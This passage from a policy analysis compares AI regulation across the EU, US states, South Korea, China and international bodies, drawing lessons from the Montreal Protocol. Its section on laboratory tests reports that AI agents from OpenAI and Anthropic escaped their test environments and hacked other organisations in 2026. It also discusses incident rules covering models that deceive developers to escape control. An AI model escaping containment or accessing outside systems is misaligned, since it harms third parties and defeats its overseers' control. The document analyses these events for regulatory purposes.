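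Since July 2026, a more promising arrangement has let each country write its own framework for testing AI in real-world conditions in vehicles, trains, aircraft and machinery. An authority must agree a plan for each test, and the country must notify the Commission of its framework before using it. If Germany and Italy wrote different frameworks for self-driving lorries, officials could compare accidents and delays under each. But the amendment does not require either country to publish those results or send its framework to the other member states.

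### Are laboratories' own tests exempt?

The Act's research exclusion became its most disputed part after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating, which raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test.

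*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports lawyers' view that the EU AI Act does not apply to AI still in development. They can cite the Act's plain wording. As quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, it "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a company puts the AI on the market or into service.

One argument against applying this exclusion is that it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. But the Act defines such testing as something a company sets out to do outside the laboratory, and both companies had meant to keep their agents inside. A stronger argument is that a company testing a model it already sells can hardly say that the test came before release.

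The third argument, made by Apollo Research, is that the Act starts to apply once a developer deploys a system internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise argues that models companies never release may still fall under the Act. On this view, an unreleased model that writes a company's code every day is in service, however the company describes it.

The Act's duties also leave it unclear whether unreleased models are covered. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use, which suggests lawmakers were thinking about laboratories. But the duty falls on companies that put a model on the market, so it may not cover one that exists only in a test. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required companies to report the OpenAI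 incident but may not require them to report future ones.

The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December 2026. It had only sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information and was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, and that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

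The dispute affects how much regulators can learn, because these tests show more about dangerous AI than anything in a national sandbox. The Next Web reports that Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that an agent had compromised another company's systems and "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. If the exclusion covers the tests, officials may have to depend on such voluntary disclosure. A laboratory could then test a far more capable agent without the agreed plan and official observer required for a start-up in Spain's sandbox.

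### Sandboxes outside the EU

Britain, Utah, Texas and Singapore have chosen different kinds of relief, from suspending a law to none at all.

| Scheme | Relief | What officials publish | Rule changed as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Growth Lab, proposed in October 2025 | Temporary changes to particular rules, under supervision | A consultation paper | None, since it is a proposal |
| Utah: AI Learning Laboratory, since 2024 | Lower fines, time to correct a breach, or release from a state rule | Details of agreements, and recommendations to lawmakers | A 2025 law on mental-health chatbots |
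| Texas: sandbox, since January 2026 | Up to 36 months of testing without certain state licences or penalties | A yearly report to the legislature | None so far |
| Singapore: Global AI Assurance Sandbox, since 2025 | None | Lessons from tests | Voluntary testing guidance |

Britain's proposal goes further than the EU's sandboxes because it would let companies depart from a rule. The government has promised not to allow exemptions from some protections, such as consumer rights and safety. It has also consulted on ways to make successful changes permanent. Officials would need to measure what happened without the rule for the proposal to be a pilot regime, rather than a way to grant exemptions to firms that asked.

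Utah's clearest result is a March 2025 law that requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies may do with users' health information. The state's AI office had chosen mental health as its first subject, consulted therapists and companies, and made an early agreement with ElizaChat, which has a chatbot for teenagers. The office had been open for less than a year when the law passed, so it was probably based more on the consultation than on results from users.

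A later Utah agreement is a better test. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor's decision each time. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, so officials can count how often a doctor would have decided differently. That count is evidence about the rule that only a licensed professional may renew a prescription. Checking 250 cases would reveal a common mistake but could easily miss one that harms one patient in a thousand.

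Texas has the most explicit reporting duties. Companies in its sandbox must report every quarter on how their systems perform, how they reduce risks and what users tell them, and the agency that runs it reports to the legislature with recommendations. The sandbox does not exempt companies from the core prohibitions in the state's AI law. Texas lawmakers next meet in regular session in January 2027, so they have had little chance to act on the reports.

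Singapore has no general AI law to exempt companies from, so its sandbox helps them with testing instead. In a pilot in early 2025, the authorities matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testers, then published the lessons. They found that testing the underlying model is not enough, because a company's own data and instructions change how the finished product behaves. The authorities used the results in a starter kit for testing such products. Another country could adopt this method without changing its law, but companies in Singapore don't have to use it.

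## Are national laws on frontier AI growing alike?

Sandboxes are voluntary, but developers of the most capable AI models now have legal duties in the EU, California, China and South Korea, and will have them in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027. The three US state laws closely resemble each other. The EU requires similar safety documents but covers more models and more kinds of harm. So far lawmakers have mostly copied each other's wording, because hardly anyone has results to compare.

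### Six sets of rules

Most of these laws set a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. California's threshold, 10^26 operations, is ten times the EU's.

| Rules | Who is covered | Safety framework | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside evaluation | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Models above 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates | Required, and sent to the AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Required by the Code, with two exceptions | €15 million or 3 per cent of yearly worldwide sales, whichever is higher |
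| California: SB 53, since January 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties need yearly revenue above $500 million | Required and published | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | Required and published | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
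| Illinois: SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | Required and published | As in New York | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | As in New York |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | Systems above 10^26 operations that meet further conditions | Risk assessment and management, with results sent to the ministry | None fixed for AI | Not required | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order to correct a breach |
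| China: generative AI measures, since August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public, whatever their size | Security assessment and registration for services that can sway public opinion | None fixed for AI; general cybersecurity rules allow four hours for serious incidents | Officials test services before registering them | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the EU and American rules with several bills and voluntary commitments. It finds four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess a model's dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risks.

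The threshold greatly affects how many models a law covers. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more were above 10^25. A company could therefore have one of the world's best models and no obligations under California's law. Lawmakers partly anticipated this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). But developers rarely publish their totals, so outsiders can only estimate who is covered.

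The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. The Code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. In California, loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers it learned in training) counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic, meaning that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it. In the summer of 2026, an agent broke out of a test and hacked another company without hurting anyone. California would probably not require a report of such an incident unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

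California's SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about unreleased models. It applies as soon as a company starts training a large enough model, whereas lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models before release. The biggest developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, normally every three months.

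The penalties differ widely. For a company with yearly sales of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, and California's is $1 million per violation.

China's rules have a different purpose. The assessment required before registration mostly covers what a chatbot tells the public. A national standard requires the chatbot to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, many of them political. Chinese guidance from 2025 covers loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary. South Korea's law is closer to the others. Its category of "high-impact" AI resembles the EU's high-risk systems, and its threshold for the largest systems is the same as the American one. When the law took effect, officials said that no Korean model had reached the threshold and promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

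### Who copied whom

The figure of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California used the same figure in SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report. A year later he signed SB 53, which adopted key elements of that report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

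New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk and fined violators up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

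Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as modelled substantially on the other two. It has New York's 72-hour deadline and adds a yearly audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers operate in all of them.

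None of this copying could have been based on results. SB 53 had applied for less than three months when New York adopted California's terms, and for about six months when Illinois acted. California's first public summary of incident reports, which will be anonymous and aggregated, is not due until January 2027. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a legislator in Illinois can't read them.

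Lawmakers did have the companies' own practice to draw on. SB 53 opens with a finding that the major developers had already written and published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law makes this compulsory and forbids developers from making false statements about their frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can no longer drop a promise without disclosing it.

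Companies and other critics also shaped what the laws left out. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53's sponsors responded to opposition by dropping independent audits planned from 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing the attorney general's power to adjust whom the law covered. CSIS sees a possible "lock-in effect", because the other states' bills quickly moved toward the milder text once California had settled on it.

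By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is partial evidence of capture. The policy moved the way the industry wanted, but nobody has shown that the stricter version would have served the public better. Leaving out audits is the hardest choice to defend. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois will have audit reports from 2028, making it the first state able to compare what companies promised with what they did.

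### How Europe wrote its Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Lawmakers left the details to a code of practice because the technology was changing quickly.

The Commission's AI Office began work on the Code in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Independent experts chaired four working groups and published three drafts. The Code was due in May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to the most capable models.

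Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and one that doesn't must show this in some other way. By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

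Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that model developers had received privileged access. The developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had large online meetings where they could submit and vote on questions. The chairs needed to know what testing the companies could realistically carry out, but other participants could not hear or contest the companies' claims.

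Industry won some arguments over the drafts and lost others. The third draft made it optional for developers to assess several risks to fundamental rights, which had previously been compulsory. The final list has four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies also argued that requiring outside evaluation went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS. The compromise reached after a long dispute requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer can't find qualified people.

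The second exception is more worrying, because a developer has little reason to search hard. The Code is still stricter here than California's law, and Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the large companies did not get everything they wanted.

### Can a federal report replace California's?

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal standard, the state treats it as complying with California's incident-reporting rules for as long as it does so. This option covers only incident reporting, so the developer must still publish a safety framework.

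A company that chooses to follow the designated federal standard violates California law if it breaks that standard, even if the standard is only guidance. For example, if California designated a federal agency's voluntary advice on reporting incidents, the company could face a state fine for ignoring that advice. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies, so California's own requirements would return if the federal rule became too weak.

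New York has a similar clause that lets a new state office approve federal rules or guidance as an alternative for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk. California must also review its definitions every year and align them with federal ones where that fits the law's purpose. These clauses let the two states join a national reporting system without waiting for Congress to override their laws, and keep their own systems if the national one is inadequate.

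### The United States as a test of consolidation

Several states have legislated on the same danger, and Congress could now write one law for everyone. *Pre-emption* is the power of federal law to override state law. Congress could adopt what the states tried by requiring safety frameworks, incident reports and perhaps audits nationally, and it might then override the state laws. Or it could override the state laws without replacing them.

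If a developer loses control of a model that then disrupts a hospital's equipment, injures several patients and puts others in immediate danger of death, New York's law requires the developer to report this within 24 hours. A federal law that adopted this requirement would have the developer report to a federal agency instead. If a federal law only removed the requirement, the developer might not have to tell anyone, and Congress would have ended New York's experiment without learning anything from it.

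| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | What it would put in their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | Stop states enforcing most AI laws | Nothing |
| December 2025 | Executive order by President Trump | Challenge the laws in court and threaten some federal funding | Nothing directly, but it calls for a national standard |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Block laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Most of the states' duties, plus licensed auditors |
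| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Narrower pre-emption | Published frameworks, audits and incident reports to a new Commerce Department official |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. When supporters tried to revive it that autumn in the yearly defence bill, members of Congress protested in a letter to the leaders of both parties (Rep. Matsui's office, 2025). Trump then signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can direct federal lawyers and money, but it can't repeal a state statute. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

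The executive order did not stop the states, and the next proposal in Congress borrowed from their laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft closely follows the state laws on frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. For incident reports, the draft uses California's deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours, not the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois.

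The draft also went beyond the laws of those three states by requiring large developers to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation* within a year and again every six months, and by allowing fines of up to $1 million a day. Connecticut had recently enacted a version of this model, according to CSIS, while Virginia had considered licensing but decided only to study it. Congress would therefore have combined the provisions on which the states agreed with a verification requirement that had almost no track record.

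In exchange, the federal draft would have halted state laws on model development for three years, probably including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. In EU terms, this would have been maximum harmonisation with an expiry date. If the halt had begun in 2027, Illinois might never have published its first audits, and no state could have tried anything stricter on model development before 2030. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI considered it the best federal attempt so far but advised against passing it without narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers.

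After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced a revised version of the frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to Capitol Releases, they narrowed the pre-emption and sharpened the audit and reporting rules, which won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. The bill was still pending in late September, when the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

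Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse and would have to be reintroduced. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that new members want strict regulation but that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. He sees this as an opening for modest rules. Congress could equally pass nothing, since Democrats have less reason to give up state laws in a deal when two of their own governors signed such laws in the past year. Until Congress acts, the state laws stand, and those of New York and Illinois take effect only days before it meets.

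So far, American consolidation consists of a shared text and a federal bill. The threat of pre-emption has probably helped, because it is harder to accuse a state of creating a patchwork of laws when its law matches its neighbours'.

### Brussels effect or one experiment among several?

Two theories could explain why the rules look alike. The first is the Brussels effect, described by Anu Bradford, in which other governments copy EU laws and global firms apply them everywhere to avoid making a separate product for Europe. It works best when firms can't easily leave the EU market and can't offer different versions of a product in different markets. Bradford's main example is the EU's data-protection law, which inspired laws in California and Brazil and which companies such as Apple and Google applied worldwide.

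Crum doubts that AI law will follow the path of privacy law. He argues that the risks of AI are much less certain than those to privacy, so no government knows enough to set the standard. Firms can also adapt an AI product to each country, and users can replace one model with another more easily than they can leave a social network. He finds the AI Act too open-ended to copy, since it prescribes procedures, leaves the standards to be set later, and regulates general-purpose models and high-risk systems differently. He therefore sees it as one experiment among several.

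The table shows little sign that legislators copied the EU. American states took their threshold from Biden's executive order and their wording from each other. They did not adopt the EU's lower threshold, its wider list of harms or its fines based on sales. South Korea took its categories partly from the EU, but used the American threshold for the largest systems. China had its rules for generative AI a year before the EU adopted the AI Act.

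CSIS prefers the term "coevolution" because the same people and companies worked on several texts. Bengio supported California's SB 1047 before he helped write the European Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote California's expert report and vice-chaired the Code's transparency group. A few large developers lobbied on all of these texts.

The other half of Bradford's theory, about firms, deserves more credit than Crum gives it. His claim that companies can divide their products by market fits a hiring tool or a car better than a frontier model. A developer trains one model and tests it before release. If an outside evaluator finds a way to make it help with a biological weapon, the developer is unlikely to fix only the European version. A few firms also dominate the market for the most capable models. If signatories of the Code bring in evaluators because Europe requires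 it, American users benefit without any American law.

But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, more than a year before the Code appeared. Similar practice in the EU and California may mean that the EU wrote down what companies already did. Firms can also temporarily withhold models from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with one that handles images as well as text.

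Crum's theory better explains the variety of rules, and the Code fits his description of a law whose content comes later. He called the Act silent on existential threats, though its preamble mentions models that copy themselves. The Code fills this gap by requiring developers to assess the risk of losing control of a model.

Governments have hardly begun to compare results in the way Crum describes. The EU, California and New York define incidents differently and collect reports that others mostly can't see. California's yearly review of its definitions must consider international standards, which is a small step toward comparison.

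Outside evaluation offers the best chance to tell the theories apart. The Code already requires it, Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California only asks developers to say whether they used outside evaluators. If developers begin to report outside evaluations in California for every large model, including any they keep out of Europe, something other than the European market is driving them. If they report these evaluations only for models they also sell in the EU, Bradford's explanation will be the better one.

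## What could turn national AI rules into binding international ones?

Frontier AI laws are growing more alike in wording, but any government can still repeal its own. To bind each other, countries would need an international rule and a reason to obey it. The best precedent outside the EU is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members report quantities that others can check, tighten some rules without a new treaty, and restrict trade with countries that stay out. The international AI bodies operating in December 2026 can do very little of this. The United States has the strongest sanctions but has shown little interest in an AI treaty.

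### The road to Montreal

Ozone high in the atmosphere shields people from ultraviolet light. In the 1970s scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many aerosol cans and refrigerators, were destroying this ozone. American shoppers reacted first, and sales of aerosol cans fell by a quarter in 1975. US agencies then took about two years to ban most uses of CFCs as propellants.

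The American example persuaded few others. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) recounts how the United States, Canada and some Nordic countries spent the next decade failing to win support for international limits on CFCs. European producers, led by the British company ICI, suspected that their American rivals already had substitutes and wanted a ban for commercial advantage. They were wrong, but the British, French and Italian governments listened to them. An American proposal for a global AI rule could easily meet the same suspicion in Beijing.

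New evidence changed the politics in the mid-1980s. Scientists found signs of an ozone "hole" above the Antarctic, and a study involving nearly all the leading researchers concluded that even 3 per cent annual growth in CFC output would probably cause dangerous damage. A manager at the American chemical company DuPont then revealed that it had stopped work on promising substitutes in 1981 because they weren't commercially viable. Producers and users of CFCs backed a global limit on growth. Supporters of a treaty could also warn that the United States might otherwise restrict trade on its own. In the view of de Búrca and colleagues, this penalty default brought hesitant governments to negotiate.

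### How the ozone rules change

The Protocol took effect in 1989 with a schedule for cutting CFCs and halons, the chemicals in many fire extinguishers. Each country reports its production, imports and exports every year. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, and the members meet annually.

Members can decide to phase out a chemical already on the list sooner, and the decision binds all of them, including those that voted against it. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) recounts that members added methyl bromide, a pesticide, by amendment in 1992 and agreed at the same meeting on procedures for countries that miss their targets.

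The 2016 Kigali Amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in cooling equipment but warm the climate. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). From 2033, countries that have ratified the amendment may not trade HFCs with those that have not, which gives the other 22 a reason to join. Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world HFC production peaked in 2023.

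Poorer countries received more time and a fund to cover their agreed extra costs. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the members set the fund at $695 million for 2027 to 2029, about half of it new money (Ozone Secretariat, 2026).

Much of the experimenting happens in technical committees, each covering a group of uses. The committee on solvents learned that the telephone company AT&T and a small firm had developed a circuit-board cleaner from terpenes, which the big CFC producers had ignored. On a site visit in Germany, experts saw a machine that soldered parts in a controlled atmosphere, so the parts needed much less cleaning. Other companies bought the machine and exchanged reports on improvements.

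To limit capture, the committees admit regulators, standard setters and companies that use the chemicals as formal members, but not companies that make the chemicals. Producers still join the working groups. In an AI version, hospitals and banks that buy models would be members, while developers would supply information without being members.

Governments fixed a common limit in the Protocol, then let firms and countries work out how to meet it. Because the Protocol did not come from comparing rival national rules, it is better evidence for a treaty that allows experiments than for one that consolidates national rules.

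The Montreal Protocol also has an independent check that AI rules lack. Scientists measure the gases in the atmosphere and compare them with what governments report. Skipped AI safety tests can't be detected this way. In Kigali, the members discussed a gap between the reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and asked for more analysis. Even with this check, they could not agree on stronger licensing and data reporting.

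#### Methyl bromide, from 16,000 tonnes to none

The Montreal Protocol has long allowed exemptions for *essential uses*, such as CFCs in asthma inhalers. It has a separate exemption for *critical uses* of methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers used in soil and warehouses. The deadline for phasing out methyl bromide was 2005 for developed countries and 2015 for developing ones.

A country that wants an exemption has to show that it has no technically and economically feasible alternative and can't meet the need from stocks. A technical committee reviews the evidence and may recommend a smaller amount. The members then decide. Approval normally covers one year, so anyone who still needs the chemical must apply again.

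The first round of exemptions looked like a defeat for the treaty. In March 2004 the members exempted 13,438 tonnes for 11 countries, about two-thirds of it for the United States, according to Expatica's *France among states to keep danger pesticide*. That November they added over 2,600 tonnes (Down To Earth (2004)), bringing the total to about two-thirds of what all developed countries had consumed in 2001. The additions even included 0.15 tonnes for churches, monuments and ships' quarters in Belgium, according to Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2004).

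The amounts then fell almost every year. The figures below come from *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) by TEAP, the Protocol's panel on technology and economics.

| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes exempted |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,700 | 16,050 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 |
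| 2018 | 299 | 244 |
| 2021 | 89.6 | 69.6 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

The 2015 rise came when the deadline for developing countries arrived. The last exemption was for strawberry plants in Canada, which promised not to request one for 2026 (Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*), and no country sent a new request in 2026. Some of the decline may hide the use of old stocks, which TEAP put at perhaps 1,000 tonnes in developing countries.

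Methyl bromide also has a permanent exemption for treating goods against pests in quarantine or before shipment. Countries report the amounts but need no approval, and TEAP (2026) estimates this use at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024. Several alternatives work at least as well for treatment before shipment, and TEAP suggests limiting the exemption to quarantine. The concentration of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has stopped falling.

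Farmers with yearly exemptions had to keep looking for substitutes, while exporters with a permanent exemption had much less reason to. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups faced different pests and costs, but it is consistent with what happened to Denmark's nitrite permits and the working-time opt-out. An AI treaty that lets a country postpone outside testing should therefore require the country to reapply every year.

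### Where this kind of regime works

Drawing on the Protocol, a programme to stop tuna fishing from killing dolphins and the UN convention on disability rights, de Búrca and colleagues propose four conditions for experimentalist governance at the global level:

1. Governments can't write a comprehensive set of rules and monitor compliance effectively.
2. They don't disagree so much about basic principles that they are stuck.
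3. Civil society, which here includes firms as well as campaigners, is deeply involved.
4. The issue is not *high politics*, meaning matters that governments control directly, where the uncertainty comes from rival states' moves and mistakes are very costly.

Frontier AI easily meets the first condition. Governments broadly agree that models should not help anyone build a biological weapon, but they disagree about whether AI needs international rules. Campaigners and firms are active, though firms have most of the information. The fourth condition is the most serious obstacle, because the United States and China both treat advanced AI as a source of military and economic power. During the Cold War, governments negotiated detailed treaties with monitoring for nuclear weapons, the classic case of high politics.

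A year later, De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, no longer listed high politics as a condition, but their new warning is hardly more encouraging for AI. They wrote that the method is unlikely to thrive when states are in serious conflict over who gains and loses, no penalty default works, and a bad response could do severe and irreversible harm.

One proposal for climate change is that governments divide the problem into sectors, each with its own regime, instead of seeking a single global bargain. For AI, governments might start with a common form for incident reports or shared tests of whether models can help with biological weapons, and leave military uses to separate talks. It is unclear whether rivals would cooperate on tests that reveal how capable their models are.

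#### The failures

De Búrca and colleagues call three failed cases "pseudo-experimentalist". Earlier sections covered two of them, the EU's coordination of employment policy and the anti-poverty programme of the international financial institutions. The third is the International Labour Organization, which had detailed conventions and yearly expert reviews but by the mid-1990s was getting few results. The experts knew too little about local conditions, and governments typically ignored their reports. The organization's leaders tried to simplify the standards, bring in campaign groups and help countries with plans, but employers' associations and trade unions had vetoes and could not agree.

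Calling these cases "pseudo-experimentalist" protects the theory from counterexamples. If an arrangement with the right design doesn't count once it fails, the successes are weaker evidence that the design works. The case is still a useful warning for AI, because a body that gave developers a formal veto would probably deadlock too.

### Seven routes to a common regime

Sabel and Zeitlin list seven ways an experimental regime can emerge across borders. Several can operate at once, and most have already begun in AI governance.

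| Route | Example | State of the route for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Governments negotiate a new regime | UN disability convention | The Council of Europe's AI convention, in general terms |
| Private groups act when governments don't | Forest Stewardship Council | Companies' safety frameworks, without an independent certifier |
| One large jurisdiction sets a rule and must consult others | US tuna rules, EU timber rules | The EU AI Act applies to foreign developers, but the duty to consult is weak |
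| One sector copies another's model | Schemes for palm oil and soy that followed forestry | Sandboxes, which came from finance |
| Separate laws converge through mutual influence | Data privacy | The furthest advanced, though in wording more than practice |
| Buyers or officials compare rival schemes | Forest labels and food safety | Hardly begun |
| A uniform global standard becomes looser, with peer review | Financial regulation | Absent, since there is no uniform standard to loosen |

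Privacy law shows how long convergence can take. From 2000, American companies agreed to follow a version of EU privacy rules, supervised by a US agency. The EU's top court struck down that arrangement in 2015 and its successor in 2020. A third has applied since 2023, but the United States still has no general federal privacy law.

Public comparison of standards deserves more attention. When retailers and government buyers compared the Forest Stewardship Council with a rival industry scheme, the industry scheme raised its standards and the council made certification cheaper. In food safety, seven large retailers agreed to accept four private standards as equivalent. Large buyers of AI could compare developers' safety frameworks in the same way, without waiting for a treaty.

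### The candidates in December 2026

| Candidate | Can it compare results? | Can it revise rules? | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, through members' reports | Only if every member accepts | Countries that ratify |
| Network of government AI institutes | Yes, for tests | It can refine test methods | No |
| UN panel and dialogue | It can review research | No | No |
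| G7 reporting framework | Partly, through companies' own answers | It can change the questions | No |
| ISO standards | Seldom | Yes | Only through a law or contract |
| US-China talks | Not so far | No | Only by political promise |

#### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only treaty among the candidates. It opened for signature in September 2024, and early signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, but it had none a year after it opened.

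The convention requires countries to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private companies, each country may choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The United States could therefore join without passing an AI law for companies, if its measures fitted the convention's purpose. Countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.

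Article 13 calls on members to enable supervised testing "as appropriate", which endorses sandboxes without requiring them. Members must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can exchange information, interpret the treaty and propose changes, but an amendment takes effect only when every member accepts it. A single government could therefore keep a useful finding out of the text, whereas no one member could block the change when the ozone treaty's members brought forward a deadline.

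Countries can give people more protection than the convention does, so a country that acts early would not lose its stricter law the way the Netherlands lost its net neutrality rules. But the convention does not specifically require testing of frontier models, so members have little detailed practice to compare.

#### The institutes' network

The government AI safety and security institutes are better at comparison. Ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, launched a network in November 2024. China was not among them. The network has since changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation.

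In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The work resembles the EU's effort to make national ratings of river quality comparable. Countries would have to do this work before a treaty could set a safety threshold.

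The network can't order a company to submit a model or a government to act on a score, and some members' institutes have few staff. Its results would gain force if national laws referred to them. For example, California, the EU and South Korea could each accept an evaluation that followed the network's method.

#### The UN and the G7

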